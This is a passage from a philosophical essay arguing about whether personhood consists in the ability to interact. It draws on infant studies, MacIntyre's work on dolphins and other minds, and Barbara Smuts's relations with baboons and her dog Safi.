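The pressure readings are less clear. At 3 months, the shift in posture as the mother reached out just missed statistical significance. The researchers also tested ten of the babies at 2 and 4 months, and in this group the shift was reliable only at 4 months. At 2 months all ten adjusted their limbs at some point, but half were already doing so while their mothers chatted, before their mothers reached for them.

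The babies may only have learned that approaching arms come before being lifted. Reddy and colleagues accept that any anticipation involves association, but reply that the babies spent most of the approach looking at their mothers' faces, and so weren't treating the arms as an impersonal event. The reply is weak because the researchers had kept only episodes in which the baby was looking towards his mother, and babies like faces anyway. Barone and Gomila themselves say that these adjustments, like the dog's excitement at the leash, can be described without mentioning self-awareness.

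In a better test, the mother would reach out in the same way whether she was about to lift the baby or tickle him. Reddy and colleagues say it is still unknown how far infants distinguish different actions directed at them. *Not Just Being Lifted* tests a different change to the routine, a delay, and reports that infants are sensitive to it.

The study also measured only how babies respond to their mothers' arms, not whether mothers respond when babies stiffen their legs. The record of Muni had a similar gap, since it showed how people answered her but not what she did about their answers. *Embodied intersubjective engagement in mother–infant tactile communication*, which compares Japanese and Scottish pairs, provides some of the missing evidence. It describes mothers adjusting the speed of their hands from moment to moment, and finds that pick-ups become more efficient between 6 and 9 months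 as mother and infant collaborate more closely.

### Pérez and Gomila's theory and the false-belief tests

Diana Pérez and Antoni Gomila have built a general theory of social understanding on findings like these. As Barone and colleagues present it, people who meet face to face recognise much of what others feel and intend directly, in their expressions and movements, without first attributing a specific thought to them, such as the belief that the toy is in the box. A baby whose mother frowns at him can react to her displeasure without having any idea what she thinks.

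Pérez and Gomila claim that this second-person understanding is more basic than theory of mind and can't be reduced to first-person or third-person understanding. The order in which children develop these abilities supports the first claim. In the standard false-belief test, a child watches someone put an object away and leave, sees another person move it, and then has to say where the first person will look. Children usually pass after they turn four, years after they begin to protest when a caregiver's face goes still.

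Some psychologists think children attribute beliefs much earlier and fail the standard test because it demands too much language, memory and self-control. In a 2009 experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues, an adult put a toy in a box, and an experimenter then moved it to another box. The adult later came back and struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. If she had been out of the room during the move, most 18-month-olds opened the box with the toy in it, apparently because they understood that she was looking in the wrong place. If she had watched the move, most helped her open the empty box.

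Later researchers could not replicate this result. More than 50 studies have used indirect tests of false belief, and Barone and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because success varies so much with the type of test. They think a child, like an ape, could pass without understanding beliefs, by keeping track of the toy and of what the adult saw.

Even if the early successes are real, the children in Buttelmann's experiment were more than a year older than the babies in the replay experiments. Anyone who explains those babies' behaviour by theory of mind must therefore assume that it is present almost from birth. Even that would not refute the interaction account, which requires an ability to interact but does not specify the mechanism behind it.

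It is harder to show that second-person understanding is irreducible. One ability can come before another and still be a simple form of it, as counting to three comes before counting to a hundred. A critic could say that a baby who sees his mother reach for him is just observing an action that happens to be aimed at him. Reddy and colleagues counter that babies anticipate being picked up at 2 or 3 months but anticipate what people will do to objects only from about 6 months. The comparison is suggestive, but adults pick babies up many times a day, and the studies of objects measured eye movements rather than posture. The interaction account depends only on the weaker claim that an individual can be a partner without having theory of mind.

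### Contingency without a partner

A more damaging possibility is that the babies detect only contingency. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, showed 5-month-olds a live video of their own moving legs and a video of legs that didn't match their movements. The babies looked longer at the mismatched legs, so they could tell the difference without a partner. Gergely and Watson (1999), in *Early social-emotional development*, discuss proposals that infants have innate mechanisms for interpreting social stimulation, including contingency detectors. A baby with such a detector would notice when his mother's picture stopped depending on what he did, whether or not he took her to be a person. Eight-month-olds also look where a non-human object turns if it has been reacting to them, which suggests that a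 machine could set off the same response.

Some findings suggest that babies do more than detect contingency. When shown their own legs, 5-month-olds preferred the picture that did not depend on what they did, but babies of 3 and 6 months who were shown their mothers preferred the picture that did. In *Facing the perfect contingency*, Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues (2007) showed fourteen 9-week-olds live and replayed pictures of themselves; eight preferred the live picture and six the replay. So a picture does not attract babies just by being responsive. But a baby's own legs move exactly when he moves them, while his mother responds a little later and not every time, so a detector tuned to that looser sort of response could produce the same pattern.

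The interaction account requires more than detection, since each party must address the other. Evidence that infants do this is much clearer towards the end of the first year. Barone and colleagues describe experiments in which 12-month-olds pointed out an object's new place to an adult who had missed the move. A child who does this is telling a particular person something that person doesn't know. If the account requires this kind of address, babies become persons at around their first birthday. If mutual attention is enough, as Gómez's view of eye contact might allow, they become persons within their first few months, though perhaps not at birth.

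Barone and colleagues conclude that infants meet the criterion, and that anyone who accepts infants must also accept some non-human primates. Terrace and colleagues see much less similarity between human infants and other primates. They say that chimpanzee mothers and infants look into each other's eyes only briefly, and that ape mothers rarely answer their infants' calls with calls of their own. Apes do grow up differently in these ways, but this doesn't establish what they are able to do. Muni made eye contact readily enough once she had partners who looked back.

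### How persons develop and what persons are

The psychologist Peter Hobson argues that emotional links with other people first draw babies into thought. Barone and Gomila take their claim that the self exists only in relation to others from Vasudevi Reddy, who led the picking-up study. A defender of the interaction account may want to conclude that being a person means being able to enter such relations.

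The strongest version of Reddy's claim is doubtful because babies learn something about themselves from their own bodies. According to *Self or (M)other?*, infants can identify their own actions as early as 3 months by noticing that what they see matches what they feel, and matching sight with touch contributes to their perception of their bodies from birth. Reddy could answer that knowing which legs are one's own is far less than being a self, and that these babies had always lived with other people. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self-Related Multisensory Information in 5-Month-Olds* links even this bodily awareness to how mothers interact with their babies. But this link would not show that a self can form only through interaction with others.

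Even if a self forms only among others, it would not follow that being a person consists in interacting with them, because a woman who learned self-awareness from her parents may keep it in solitude. Locke could therefore accept this account of development and still say that reason and self-awareness make her a person. Barone and colleagues write that personhood "emerges from the second-person interactions" among members of the moral community, which could describe either how persons come about or what they are. To support the second reading, a defender would have to show that adults' self-awareness still depends on other people, which no experiment with babies could establish. Perhaps, for example, a woman alone on an island can think about herself only by imagining what somebody would say to her.

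If the account requires only a present capacity, it doesn't need the developmental argument. A man who came into existence this morning, fully grown and with no parents or childhood, would count as a person straight away if he could ask for a chair and answer when someone asked him for his. Whether a baby counts would likewise depend on what he can already do with his mother, not on how their exchanges will shape him later.

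## Dolphins and MacIntyre's argument about knowing other minds

Alasdair MacIntyre wrote about dolphins mainly to correct the mistaken view that people have an animal nature with a second, distinctively human nature added on top. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argues that human reason grows out of abilities that people share with other intelligent animals, and that it never stops depending on those abilities. Mendonsa notes in *A. MacIntyre's Views on Animal Rationality* that MacIntyre came to think he had been wrong to leave biology out of ethics. To make his case, MacIntyre had to explain how one mind knows another, and that explanation is the part of his book that bears on the interaction account.

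### The evidence about dolphins

Latar, in *I Am My Animal Body*, lists what MacIntyre took from dolphin research. Dolphins live in groups with a definite social structure, learn new sounds easily, and communicate in several ways. They feel fear and stress, play on purpose, hunt together and deal with other species, including humans. MacIntyre also relies on people who had worked closely with dolphins and concluded that dolphins recognise things they have met before, want things, make judgments and act to achieve particular ends.

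These conclusions matter more to MacIntyre than the facts about herds and hunting, and they are easier to challenge. A trainer who has spent years with a dolphin may know it better than anyone else, but she may also see what she hopes to see.

Later experiments give MacIntyre some support that doesn't depend on a trainer's impressions. Each bottlenose dolphin develops a distinctive call, its signature whistle. In 2013 Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played computer-made copies of these whistles to wild dolphins. A dolphin that heard a copy of its own whistle tended to call back, but did not answer the whistles of others. So dolphins can probably get each other's attention with something like a name.

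In 2018 Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues had pairs of dolphins swim across a lagoon and press two underwater buttons within a second of each other. The pairs could succeed even when one dolphin set off as much as 20 seconds early, because the first to arrive waited for its partner. The waiting dolphin may simply have learned to press when it saw another dolphin about to press, but its timing still depended on what its partner did, which is part of reciprocal contingency. Together, the evidence of address from the whistle experiment and of adjustment from the button experiment makes a reasonable case that dolphins interact in the second person, although neither experiment followed a long exchange.

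Fieldwork has complicated the idea that dolphins have a definite social structure. Groups often split up and re-form, and the structure differs between communities of the same species and even between individuals in one community. If anything, this helps MacIntyre, since a dolphin whose companions keep changing has more individuals to recognise and deal with. Brain size is weaker evidence for his argument. Dolphins have the largest brains relative to body size of any animals except humans, and one view is that the demands of social life explain this, but we can't tell how an animal uses its brain from size alone.

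### How one mind knows another

According to an old and natural theory, a person has direct access only to her own mind. She sees that other people behave roughly as she does, and infers that they have minds too. The inference gets weaker as the other creature gets less like her. Northcott (2003), in *Do Dolphins Carry the Cross*, attributes the theory to René Descartes, who also held that animals are machines that feel no pain. MacIntyre thinks the theory is wrong about people in the first place. His argument has roughly these steps:

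1. Children learn what others feel and intend by dealing with them. They respond to other people, who respond in turn, and the children respond to that.
2. What they acquire is practical knowledge, an ability to interpret others and respond to them. It does not rest on an inference from behaviour.
3. People do sometimes have to work out what someone is thinking, but when they do so they rely on this more basic knowledge.
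4. Neither party needs language for it. Infants have it before they speak, and people have it with some of the animals they live or work with.
5. Someone who deals with a dolphin in this way can therefore know something of what it feels and wants. A general doubt about whether dolphins have minds starts from the wrong place, because it treats their minds as a hypothesis to explain their movements.

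Social Science Library's *Humans as Contrasted with, Humans as Included in the Class of Animals* mentions MacIntyre's comparison of a child who learns to say "It hurts" with a dog that learns to sit. Suppose a girl falls over and cries. Her father picks her up, asks where it hurts, and rubs her knee, and she calms down or pushes his hand away. She learns the words while he is already responding to her pain. A dog and its trainer also read each other's movements and tone of voice. Neither the father nor the trainer first asks whether there is a mind behind the behaviour.

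MacIntyre writes that knowledge of other minds "does not have and does not need inferential justification." Pereira (2021), in *Dependência e racionalidade*, concludes from this that people come to understand other species through contact with them and cannot separate the understanding from the contact.

The argument is strong against a general doubt about human minds. A woman who wonders whether her brother is really sorry compares his voice now with how he sounded when she could tell. If she had never been able to tell what anyone felt, she would have nothing to compare it with, and it is hard to see how she could have learned the word "sorry".

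MacIntyre's argument is weaker against a general doubt about dolphins. People could stop crediting dolphins with feelings and still use the same words for each other, so the sceptic about dolphins does not undermine his own vocabulary. MacIntyre has to rely on how well people and dolphins get on together, and particular doubts about that are always reasonable. In the 1980s Louis Herman taught a dolphin named Akeakamai to follow sequences of gestures. She could distinguish an instruction to take the surfboard to the person from one to take the person to the surfboard, which used the same gestures in a different order. Someone who has no doubt that Akeakamai has a mind can still ask whether she understood that her trainer was telling her something, or had only learned which sequence went with which trick. MacIntyre does not settle this question, and his argument does not depend on settling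 it.

Österman, in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, asks why interaction should be necessary. Perhaps one could learn what another creature thinks by comparing its reactions with one's own and working out what its sounds mean. The philosopher Donald Davidson held a similar view. Dolphin research partly supports this objection, since a scientist can learn a good deal about how dolphins treat each other from recordings alone. MacIntyre could reply that the scientist knows what an answer is only because she has spent her life answering people and being answered by them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that she must also interact with dolphins to understand them.

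A more radical objection is that there is no distinct second-person knowledge. In *Is Second-Person Relatedness a Factor in the Faculty of Understanding?*, Fogassy (2024) attributes this view to several philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and Daniel Dennett, who he says reduce the second-person perspective to the first-person or third-person one. Fogassy replies that languages have special forms for "you", and that when two people look at a candle together, each one's experience includes the other as a fellow observer. The special forms show only that people have a special way of speaking to each other. The candle is a better example, though a critic can say that each person just sees the candle and sees the other looking at it. If the critic is right, MacIntyre may still be correct that people don't infer each other's minds, because seeing is not inferring. But he would lose his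 reason for thinking that they know each other by responding to each other's responses.

### Whether a dolphin can believe anything

Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs. In his view, believing something requires understanding that the belief might be false, and only language users understand that. He also thought that we cannot say exactly what an animal believes if it has no language. If a dog chases a cat up an oak and barks underneath, it might believe that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree in the garden, or in the tree the cat climbed last week. A person could say which of these they meant, but nothing the dog does seems to show which it believes.

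MacIntyre accepts that believers need concepts, but he thinks some animals have them. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, which Latar retells. A dog barking at a cat in a tree sees and smells the cat running into the neighbour's yard, then stops barking and runs after it. MacIntyre says that the dog has changed its belief because of what it perceived, and so has an elementary ability to distinguish true from false. He calls this ability prelinguistic, and he prefers that word to "nonlinguistic" for dolphins and chimpanzees. He argues that it would be hard to understand how children learn to use the words "true" and "false" if they did not already have some grasp of the difference. According to Patheos' *The Mark of Man*, he thinks adult belief develops from, and still partly depends on, forms of belief that humans share with other animals.

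The example doesn't quite show what he needs. The dog was right as long as the cat was in the tree, and it changed its mind because the cat moved. Keeping up with a changing world is different from discovering a mistake. A better case would be a dog that barks up the wrong tree, finds no scent on the trunk, and goes back to look for the trail. Davidson would also ask for some sign that the dog was surprised to have been wrong. MacIntyre says that dolphins and gorillas make mistakes and correct them. This is very likely true, but an animal can correct a mistake without any idea that it had believed something false.

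Österman thinks MacIntyre concedes too much to Davidson by looking for concepts in the first place. She prefers the view of Norman Malcolm, a philosopher who followed Ludwig Wittgenstein. For Malcolm, to say that a cat watching a mouse hole believes a mouse may come out is to place its behaviour in the larger pattern of how cats hunt mice. To say that a baby reaching for a bottle believes there is milk in it is to say little more than that he reaches for it and would reject it if it tasted of chalk. On this view, the belief isn't a separate cause of the behaviour. Österman argues that MacIntyre does treat beliefs as separate causes, and so brings back the hidden mind he meant to get rid of.

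Her criticism is partly right. If a dolphin's belief is a separate state that causes its behaviour, people need some way to learn of the belief from the behaviour, and the obvious way is inference. But MacIntyre can reply that people often see such a state directly, as they see that a man is angry, even if his anger also causes him to shout. Malcolm's view has trouble with a cat that sits beside a mouse hole with its eyes half shut. The cat may be waiting for a mouse or enjoying the sun, and there seems to be a fact about which it is doing, even if nothing in its behaviour that afternoon reveals the answer.

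The interaction account does not depend on which side of this dispute is right, because a dolphin that answers its whistle is responding to a call whether or not it has a belief about who is calling.

### Reasons for action and the animal's world

Anthony Kenny, another philosopher whom MacIntyre opposes, grants that animals pursue goals but denies that they act for reasons. An animal cannot give a reason, he argues, so it cannot have one. MacIntyre replies with an account of what having a reason involves. First Things' *Still Waiting for Benedict* quotes the key sentence as a specimen of bad prose, and it is certainly hard to read, but the idea is exact. Someone does x for the reason that x will bring about y if two things are true:

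- she judges that x will bring about y;
- she would not do x if she judged otherwise, unless she also had some other good z in view and judged that x would bring that about.

Dolphins can act for a reason without being able to give one. Suppose some dolphins drive a shoal of fish towards a mudbank to trap it. If they judge that this will trap the fish, and would stop if they judged that it wouldn't, they are acting for a reason. If they would carry on anyway because they enjoy the chase, they are pursuing another good, play.

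MacIntyre also argues that people can reflect on their reasons only because they already have reasons to reflect on. A man who swerves to avoid a child on a bicycle has a reason to swerve even if nobody ever asks him what it was. This is a good reply to Kenny, but it does not show that a creature which could never state a reason has one. The argument depends mostly on the word "judges". A sceptic could describe a well-trained habit that starts when the fish bunch together and stops when they scatter, and this habit would also pass a test of what the dolphins would do if things were different. The case for judgment gets stronger as the dolphins cope with more unfamiliar situations.

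Martin Heidegger made a more sweeping claim in lectures of 1929 and 1930, where he called animals "poor in world". He thought that a lizard on a warm rock has some relation to the rock, but not to the rock as a rock. MacIntyre objects that Heidegger treats all nonhuman animals alike. *Humanos y animales superiores* (Acosta, 2018) quotes MacIntyre as saying that dolphins and gorillas do more than react to stimuli. In his view, they live in a world in which some things matter to them, and they respond according to how they classify and interpret those things. The objection succeeds against any argument that generalizes from lizards to all animals. A follower of Heidegger could still say that even a dolphin does not grasp a fish as a fish, but would have to explain what the dolphin lacks besides the word.

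### Becoming an independent reasoner

MacIntyre thinks that people reason partly as dolphins do, but that language lets them ask whether their reasons are good ones. They can also stand back from what they want at the moment and imagine different futures. He calls a person who does these things for herself an independent practical reasoner, and Pereira stresses that for MacIntyre only human beings become one.

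They need other people's help to do it. For a small child, wanting chocolate is reason enough to take it. Somebody has to teach her that her health is also a good, and sometimes counts against eating the chocolate. Parents who can't resist chocolate themselves will have trouble teaching her this, so she depends on the virtues of the people who bring her up as well as on their food and protection. She doesn't outgrow this dependence. Northcott points out that on MacIntyre's view no one's moral judgment is infallible, and that others may see more clearly than she does what would be good for her.

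MacIntyre calls the relationships that make this possible networks of giving and receiving. A woman receives care as a child, gives it to her own children and perhaps to a sick neighbour, and needs it again when she is old. Those who look after her then need not be the people she looked after. According to Northcott, MacIntyre finds such networks among dolphins and apes too. Dolphins get hurt and fall ill, and Latar reports MacIntyre's view that they cannot flourish without the help of other dolphins.

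MacIntyre sees dependence as an ordinary part of human life. He describes disability as "a matter of more or less", and everyone moves up and down this scale, often unexpectedly. A man who breaks his leg becomes more disabled, and may become less so as it heals. Moral philosophers have usually written as though healthy adults were the norm and disabled people were a separate group to whom the healthy might be kind. MacIntyre thinks this is wrong because every healthy adult was once unable to feed himself.

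Northcott agrees with MacIntyre about dependence but doubts that biology can support the ethics. He thinks MacIntyre overlooks how far Christian communities learned from the story of the crucifixion to give the weak a special place. Even without Northcott's theology, the fact that dolphins help a sick companion does not show that people ought to care for a disabled stranger, and many human communities have not done so. MacIntyre's better argument is that nobody becomes an independent reasoner without first receiving care they could not repay at the time. But this argument explains how reasoners develop, so, like the evidence from infancy, it does not settle what a person is. The scale of disability also leaves open whether a human being who can give nothing back is a person.

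### What MacIntyre says about persons

MacIntyre claims that dolphins have thoughts, beliefs and reasons for acting, and that people can know this by dealing with them. He does not claim that dolphins are persons, nor does he define a person as someone who can take part in interaction. Acosta says that MacIntyre does not ask anyone to call the higher animals persons, only to recognise that their development has some analogy with human conduct.

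Like Rodríguez Comellas, Acosta thinks a rational nature is enough for personhood, so that a baby with a severe mental disability is a person and a dolphin is not. MacIntyre's argument about other minds doesn't rule this out. MacIntyre draws heavily on Thomas Aquinas, and he could side with Boethius and Acosta and still insist that he knows what a dolphin wants.

So readers must add a theory of personhood themselves. Latar finds in the book a picture of the human person as a creature in need, but this picture covers only human persons and does not explain what makes them persons. Aaltola's interactive approach comes closest to the theory that MacIntyre's argument suggests. The best-known case for dolphins as persons, Thomas White's *In Defense of Dolphins* (2007), instead argues that they have the features philosophers usually require, such as self-awareness and control over their own behaviour.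 That is a property account, so it would apply even to a dolphin that had never met another.

### From knowing persons to being one

Even if people know others as persons by interacting with them, it does not follow that to be a person is to be able to interact. A defender of the interaction account may want to draw that conclusion from MacIntyre, but his own subject is thoughts and feelings, which are not interactions. A mother may know that her son has a toothache because he winces when she touches his cheek, but the toothache is not the wincing, and he had it in the night while she was asleep. A dolphin can likewise be in pain when it is alone and has no one to respond to.

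The interaction account also does not depend on the claim that knowing other minds requires interaction. If scientists could learn everything about dolphins from recordings, they would not need to interact with dolphins to know them. But the dolphins on the recordings would still be calling and answering each other, as dolphins did long before any human swam with them.

The best repair is to say that some abilities can be observed directly when someone uses them. A woman finds out whether a man can waltz by waltzing with him. She observes his ability in use, rather than inferring it from his steps as she might infer a fever from his flushed face. In the same way, someone who speaks to a man and gets an answer observes, in use, the ability that the interaction account calls being a person. Österman's description of a dog and its trainer fits this well. They seek or avoid each other's eyes,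 and each changes how the other behaves. She says that this interplay is itself a kind of communication, and does more than convey information about what each of them wants.

The repair answers the charge that the account confuses the evidence for personhood with personhood. It also explains why a failed exchange can be weak evidence against personhood. If the waltz goes badly, the woman may be the one who can't dance. Similarly, an exchange with a dolphin may fail because human beings are slow in the water and cannot echolocate. Dolphins' dealings with each other are therefore the fairer test of whether they are persons.

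But the repair assumes that the ability to interact is what makes someone a person, which is the point in dispute. Locke could accept the description of the waltz. He would say that reason and self-awareness make the man a person, and that when he answers the woman, she encounters his ability to answer directly and also gets good evidence that he can reason and is aware of himself. How she came to know these things does not decide between the two views.

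A defender of the interaction account needs a separate reason for making the ability to interact the test of personhood, and MacIntyre doesn't supply one. The choice matters most when a being has either reason or the ability to interact, but not both. Young's Grundy, who takes people for automata, is intelligent and conscious but cannot address anybody. A dolphin can call a companion and wait for it, but may never think about itself as the same being from one year to the next. The interaction account counts the dolphin as a person but not Grundy, while Locke's definition probably counts Grundy but not the dolphin.

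## Baboons, a dog and the question whether relations reveal persons or make them

The primatologist Barbara Smuts set out to observe wild baboons without getting involved with them and found that she couldn't. In *Encounters With Animal Minds*, Smuts (2001) describes following a troop of 135 baboons in Kenya for two years, from dawn until they reached their sleeping cliffs at dusk. She came to regard them as persons, and her definition of a person is closer to the interaction account than anything in MacIntyre. Her case also raises the question, for that account, of whether her relations with the baboons showed her what they already were or gave them a standing they did not have before.

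### Learning to greet a baboon

At first the baboons moved away whenever Smuts came near. She learned to stop earlier, when mothers began calling their infants back. Later, if she got too close, the baboons gave her a dirty look and she moved away. Smuts thinks they had stopped treating her as an object to avoid and begun treating her as someone they could communicate with.

The main convention she had to learn concerned personal space. A baboon rarely approaches a higher-ranking one without first grunting and getting a sign that it is safe, usually an answering grunt or a friendly face with ears flat and brows raised. A high-ranking female who wants to greet a baby often stops and grunts before she reaches its mother, but if she wants the mother's feeding place, she usually just walks in. Baboons keep more distance after a fight, and close friends may keep none.

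Experienced primatologists had told Smuts to ignore any animal that approached her, so that it would lose interest. One day a female baboon about two feet away grunted softly several times. Smuts turned to see whom the baboon was grunting at and found no other baboon within 15 yards. After that, Smuts usually answered an approach with a grunt or brief eye contact, and the baboons generally paid her less attention than when she ignored them. She realised that ignoring an approach is rarely neutral among baboons. Close relatives ignore each other out of trust, and rival males do it to show that they won't submit.

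In Tanzania, an adolescent male chimpanzee named Goblin slapped and punched Smuts for a couple of weeks, and the research director advised her to ignore him. Then Goblin tried to steal her rain poncho, and she hit him on the nose. He went whimpering to the alpha male and never bothered her again. Smuts later saw a female chimpanzee hit Goblin for similar harassment. She concluded that females either submit to such a male or fight back, and that she had confused Goblin by doing neither.

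Later research supports her view that observers aren't neutral. *Habituation is not neutral or equal* questions the assumption that habituated animals treat researchers as part of the background. According to *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns*, baboons in one habituated group reacted to observers as they would to a serious social threat, and some baboons consistently tolerated people better than others did. But the researchers measured when baboons looked at an approaching person and when they moved away, and an animal can do both without regarding the person as a partner.

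A simpler explanation of why grunting back seemed to work is that the baboons may have just got used to Smuts, who began by ignoring them and answered them only later. In *Risk perception and terrestriality in primates*, the likelihood that baboons were watching the observers fell below 5% after 95 days in one troop and 44 days in another. Smuts could have ruled out habituation by alternating between ignoring the baboons and answering them, much as researchers added a second live period to the experiments with replayed mothers.

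### What Smuts and Safi worked out

After her years in Africa, Smuts adopted Safi, an eight-month-old stray dog, from an animal shelter. She spoke to Safi in whole sentences instead of training her with commands. When Safi wanted something, she sat up very straight and stared into Smuts's eyes. Smuts would say "Show me what you want", and Safi usually walked towards the thing, stopped a few feet away and pointed her nose at it. Smuts once put a bag of cookies on a high shelf and, when Safi stared at her, said they were gone. Safi turned her head to point at the shelf, then looked back at Smuts, who felt that the dog had caught her lying.

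This exchange includes the part missing from the record of Muni. Safi asks, Smuts refuses, and Safi responds to the refusal. But it happened only once, and a hungry dog may look from the food to the person who can reach it regardless of what that person says. It would help to know what Safi does when Smuts stays silent.

Smuts also followed rules that came from Safi. She learned not to step over Safi while the dog was sleeping, and to clean her belly only with a very soft cloth. When Smuts suggested a bath, Safi usually climbed into the tub, but sometimes she went to the kitchen instead and stayed there until the mud was dry enough to brush off.

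### Smuts's definition of a person

Smuts describes these arrangements in a reply printed with the novelist J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals* (1999). She defines a person as any animal, human or not, that can take part in personal relationships, in which each party treats the other as an individual with its own experience. For Smuts, personhood is a way of being in relation to others, so "no one other than the subject can give it or take it away". People usually think of it instead as an essential quality that they discover in another or fail to find.

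Smuts's definition isn't quite consistent, because it treats personhood as both a capacity and a way of being in relation. An animal has a capacity even when it is alone, but it can only be in relation with someone else. She also says that a human who treats an animal as an anonymous object gives up his own personhood. If personhood is a capacity, he keeps it, since a man who kicks a dog can still ask his daughter about her day and listen to the answer. The remark makes more sense as a criticism of his behaviour. The capacity reading also explains best why outsiders cannot take away Safi's personhood, any more than a persecutor can take away his victims'.

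Smuts's definition is stricter than the interaction account in one way, since it requires a personal relationship and the man and woman in the waiting room are strangers. Her 2001 article distinguishes seven levels of relation. At the third, an animal recognises her as an individual. At the fourth, which is all the interaction account requires, it recognises her as a social being and the two can communicate. The higher levels add mutual benefit, then attachment for its own sake, and finally a feeling that two minds have merged.

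### A baboon that no human has met

Suppose a troop of baboons lives in a valley that no human has ever entered. On the objective view, a baboon there is a person if it can address other baboons and answer them, and a visit from Smuts would only reveal that it is a person.

Her story supports that view, because the baboons must have been greeting each other before she learned how they did it. Researchers have since studied these greetings without taking part in them. *To grunt or not to grunt* (Silk, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) found that female olive baboons, the species Smuts studied, were less likely to behave aggressively towards a female they approached if they grunted, and more likely to be friendly and to handle her infant. *Strategic Use of Affiliative Vocalizations by Wild Female Baboons* (Silk, Seyfarth and Cheney, 2016) found that females of another baboon species grunted on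 28% of approaches to other adult females. The grunts seemed to signal harmless intentions between females whose relationship wasn't necessarily close or predictable. This fits Smuts's observation that close companions often don't bother to greet each other.

On a conferral view that leaves the conferring to human beings, the baboon in the valley is not yet a person. It becomes one when somebody like Smuts befriends it, even if nothing about the baboon changes. Some statuses do work this way. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, even if she is asleep at the time. But people usually think it matters much more whether a victim is a person than whether she is an aunt. On this view, a poacher who shot the baboon would have killed a person only if Smuts had already befriended it. A defender can say that the shooting would be wrong either way because the baboon could suffer. That's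 a good reason not to shoot it, but it doesn't explain why knowing Smuts should decide whether the victim was a person.

On another conferral view, the troop confers personhood. The baboon is then probably a person, but it may lose that standing if the others reject it. Smuts knew an outcast juvenile, Cicero, who often followed her and sat quietly a few feet away. Cicero may have been less of a person than the rest of the troop on this view, but if personhood is a capacity, he may have had as much of it as they did and just lacked partners.

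Relations can also improve the abilities they reveal. Smuts thinks Safi became so attentive partly because she lived with someone who paid attention to her. This is compatible with the objective view, as is the idea that infants learn from their mothers to take turns.

### Becoming a person through a community

In the best-known community views, people earn personhood rather than being given it as others please. Jecker and Atuire (2025), in *What is a person?*, compare the dominant Western idea that a person's special worth comes from inner capacities with an idea widespread in sub-Saharan Africa, that persons exist only within their communal relationships. A saying puts it that a person is a person through other persons. Jecker and Atuire quote the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who wrote that individuals outside any community are "mere danglers to whom the description 'person' does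 not fully apply". On such accounts people have personhood to different degrees and can gain more of it during their lives. A young man might become more fully a person by looking after his parents and helping to settle his neighbours' quarrels.

This is a plausible account of moral growth, and it can be true even if the young man has been able to interact since infancy. African philosophers disagree about how much the community contributes. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* considers the work of both Menkiti and the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who argued that someone must already be a person to acquire the status and habits that a community gives.

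Jecker and Atuire propose their own theory, Emergent Personhood, which bases personhood on social relations but also holds that all human beings are moral equals. It allows animals and even ecosystems to be persons, though it gives priority to humans. Since they want a theory for human beings and not a "view from nowhere", they could coherently refuse to say what a baboon is apart from any relation to people. But then Smuts cannot have discovered by befriending the baboons that they were already persons. It is also hard to derive the equality of all humans from relations alone, since some people have far fewer and poorer relationships than others.

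Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, turn to relations because, they argue, criteria such as rationality, sentience and species tend to shut out animals and marginalised groups of people. They are right about the danger, but communities shut out individuals too. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* opens with two quotations, one about the bond between kinsmen and the other about hosts who present a live sheep to their guests. The guests clap in thanks, and someone takes the sheep away for slaughter. A Christmas goose has much the same place in a European family. The philosopher Nicolas Delon tries to avoid excluding animals by basing personhood on a moral community that they can belong to.

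A conferral view works well for persons in the legal sense. A court could make Safi a legal person without learning anything new about her. Sakr (2025), in *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons*, replies to Jecker and Atuire that societies create legal persons because it is useful, while moral personhood does not depend on politics or convenience.

### The objection from projection

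According to the objection from projection, Smuts may be supplying both sides of the relation herself. A child does this when she pours tea for a doll, asks whether it wants sugar, and answers for it.

Smuts is most exposed to it when she describes minds merging. Once, when she was very low, her dog Safi stopped playing in a river, lay down on an island about thirty feet away and held her gaze for about twenty minutes. Smuts's mood lifted. She admits that she cannot know what Safi experienced, but she thinks it was similar to her own experience, because Safi behaved like people with whom she had shared such moments. But Smuts could observe only her own mood from the inside, and Safi might have improved it by lying there and looking at her, without sharing any experience.

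If Smuts was projecting, the objective view loses some evidence about Safi but could still be true. A conferral view has a harder problem, because it must say whether the partner has to respond. If a human being can make something a person just by relating to it, it is unclear why a sufficiently loved doll isn't one. If the partner has to respond, then personhood depends partly on what the partner can do. The same problem arises with machines that people talk to.

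MacIntyre would reply that general doubt about animal minds starts from the wrong place, but doubts about projection usually concern a particular animal. Aaltola addresses scepticism more directly in *Animal Minds, Skepticism and the Affective Stance* (2010). She argues that describing animals only by external mechanisms rests on presumptions that need examining too. Drawing on Wittgenstein's followers, she suggests an "affective stance", responding to an animal as a creature with feelings instead of treating it as a puzzle about knowledge. She adds that this stance will lead to relativism and conservatism unless we check where our beliefs about animals come from. She is right, because someone who adores his spaniel and despises rats is responding to both with feeling.

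Living among baboons doesn't force anyone to agree with Smuts. *Suspending Belief* (Candea 2013) describes scientists on two research projects who try to remain sceptics while living with animals, though people sometimes say that nobody who really lives with animals could.

Smuts's best reply is that she did not supply the animals' responses, since they often did not do what she wanted or expected. Unlike the doll, which never refuses its tea, Safi refuses about half the time when Smuts asks her to drop a toy. The baboons gave Smuts dirty looks, and Goblin kept hitting her while she followed expert advice. But a car that won't start also fails to do what its driver wants, so a refusal is evidence of interaction only if it depends on what the other party has just done, as Safi's walk to the kitchen seems to depend on the suggestion of a bath.

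### Telling projection from response

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, recommends severe tests, roughly those that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Safi's habit of lying down next to Smuts when Smuts is sad isn't a severe test of whether Safi means to comfort her, because Smuts might have seen comfort in almost any quiet behaviour. Halina also argues that sceptics can't weaken an experiment just by thinking up another explanation, though they may weaken it by finding a confound. The objection from projection is therefore strongest when it identifies where the human could have produced the result.

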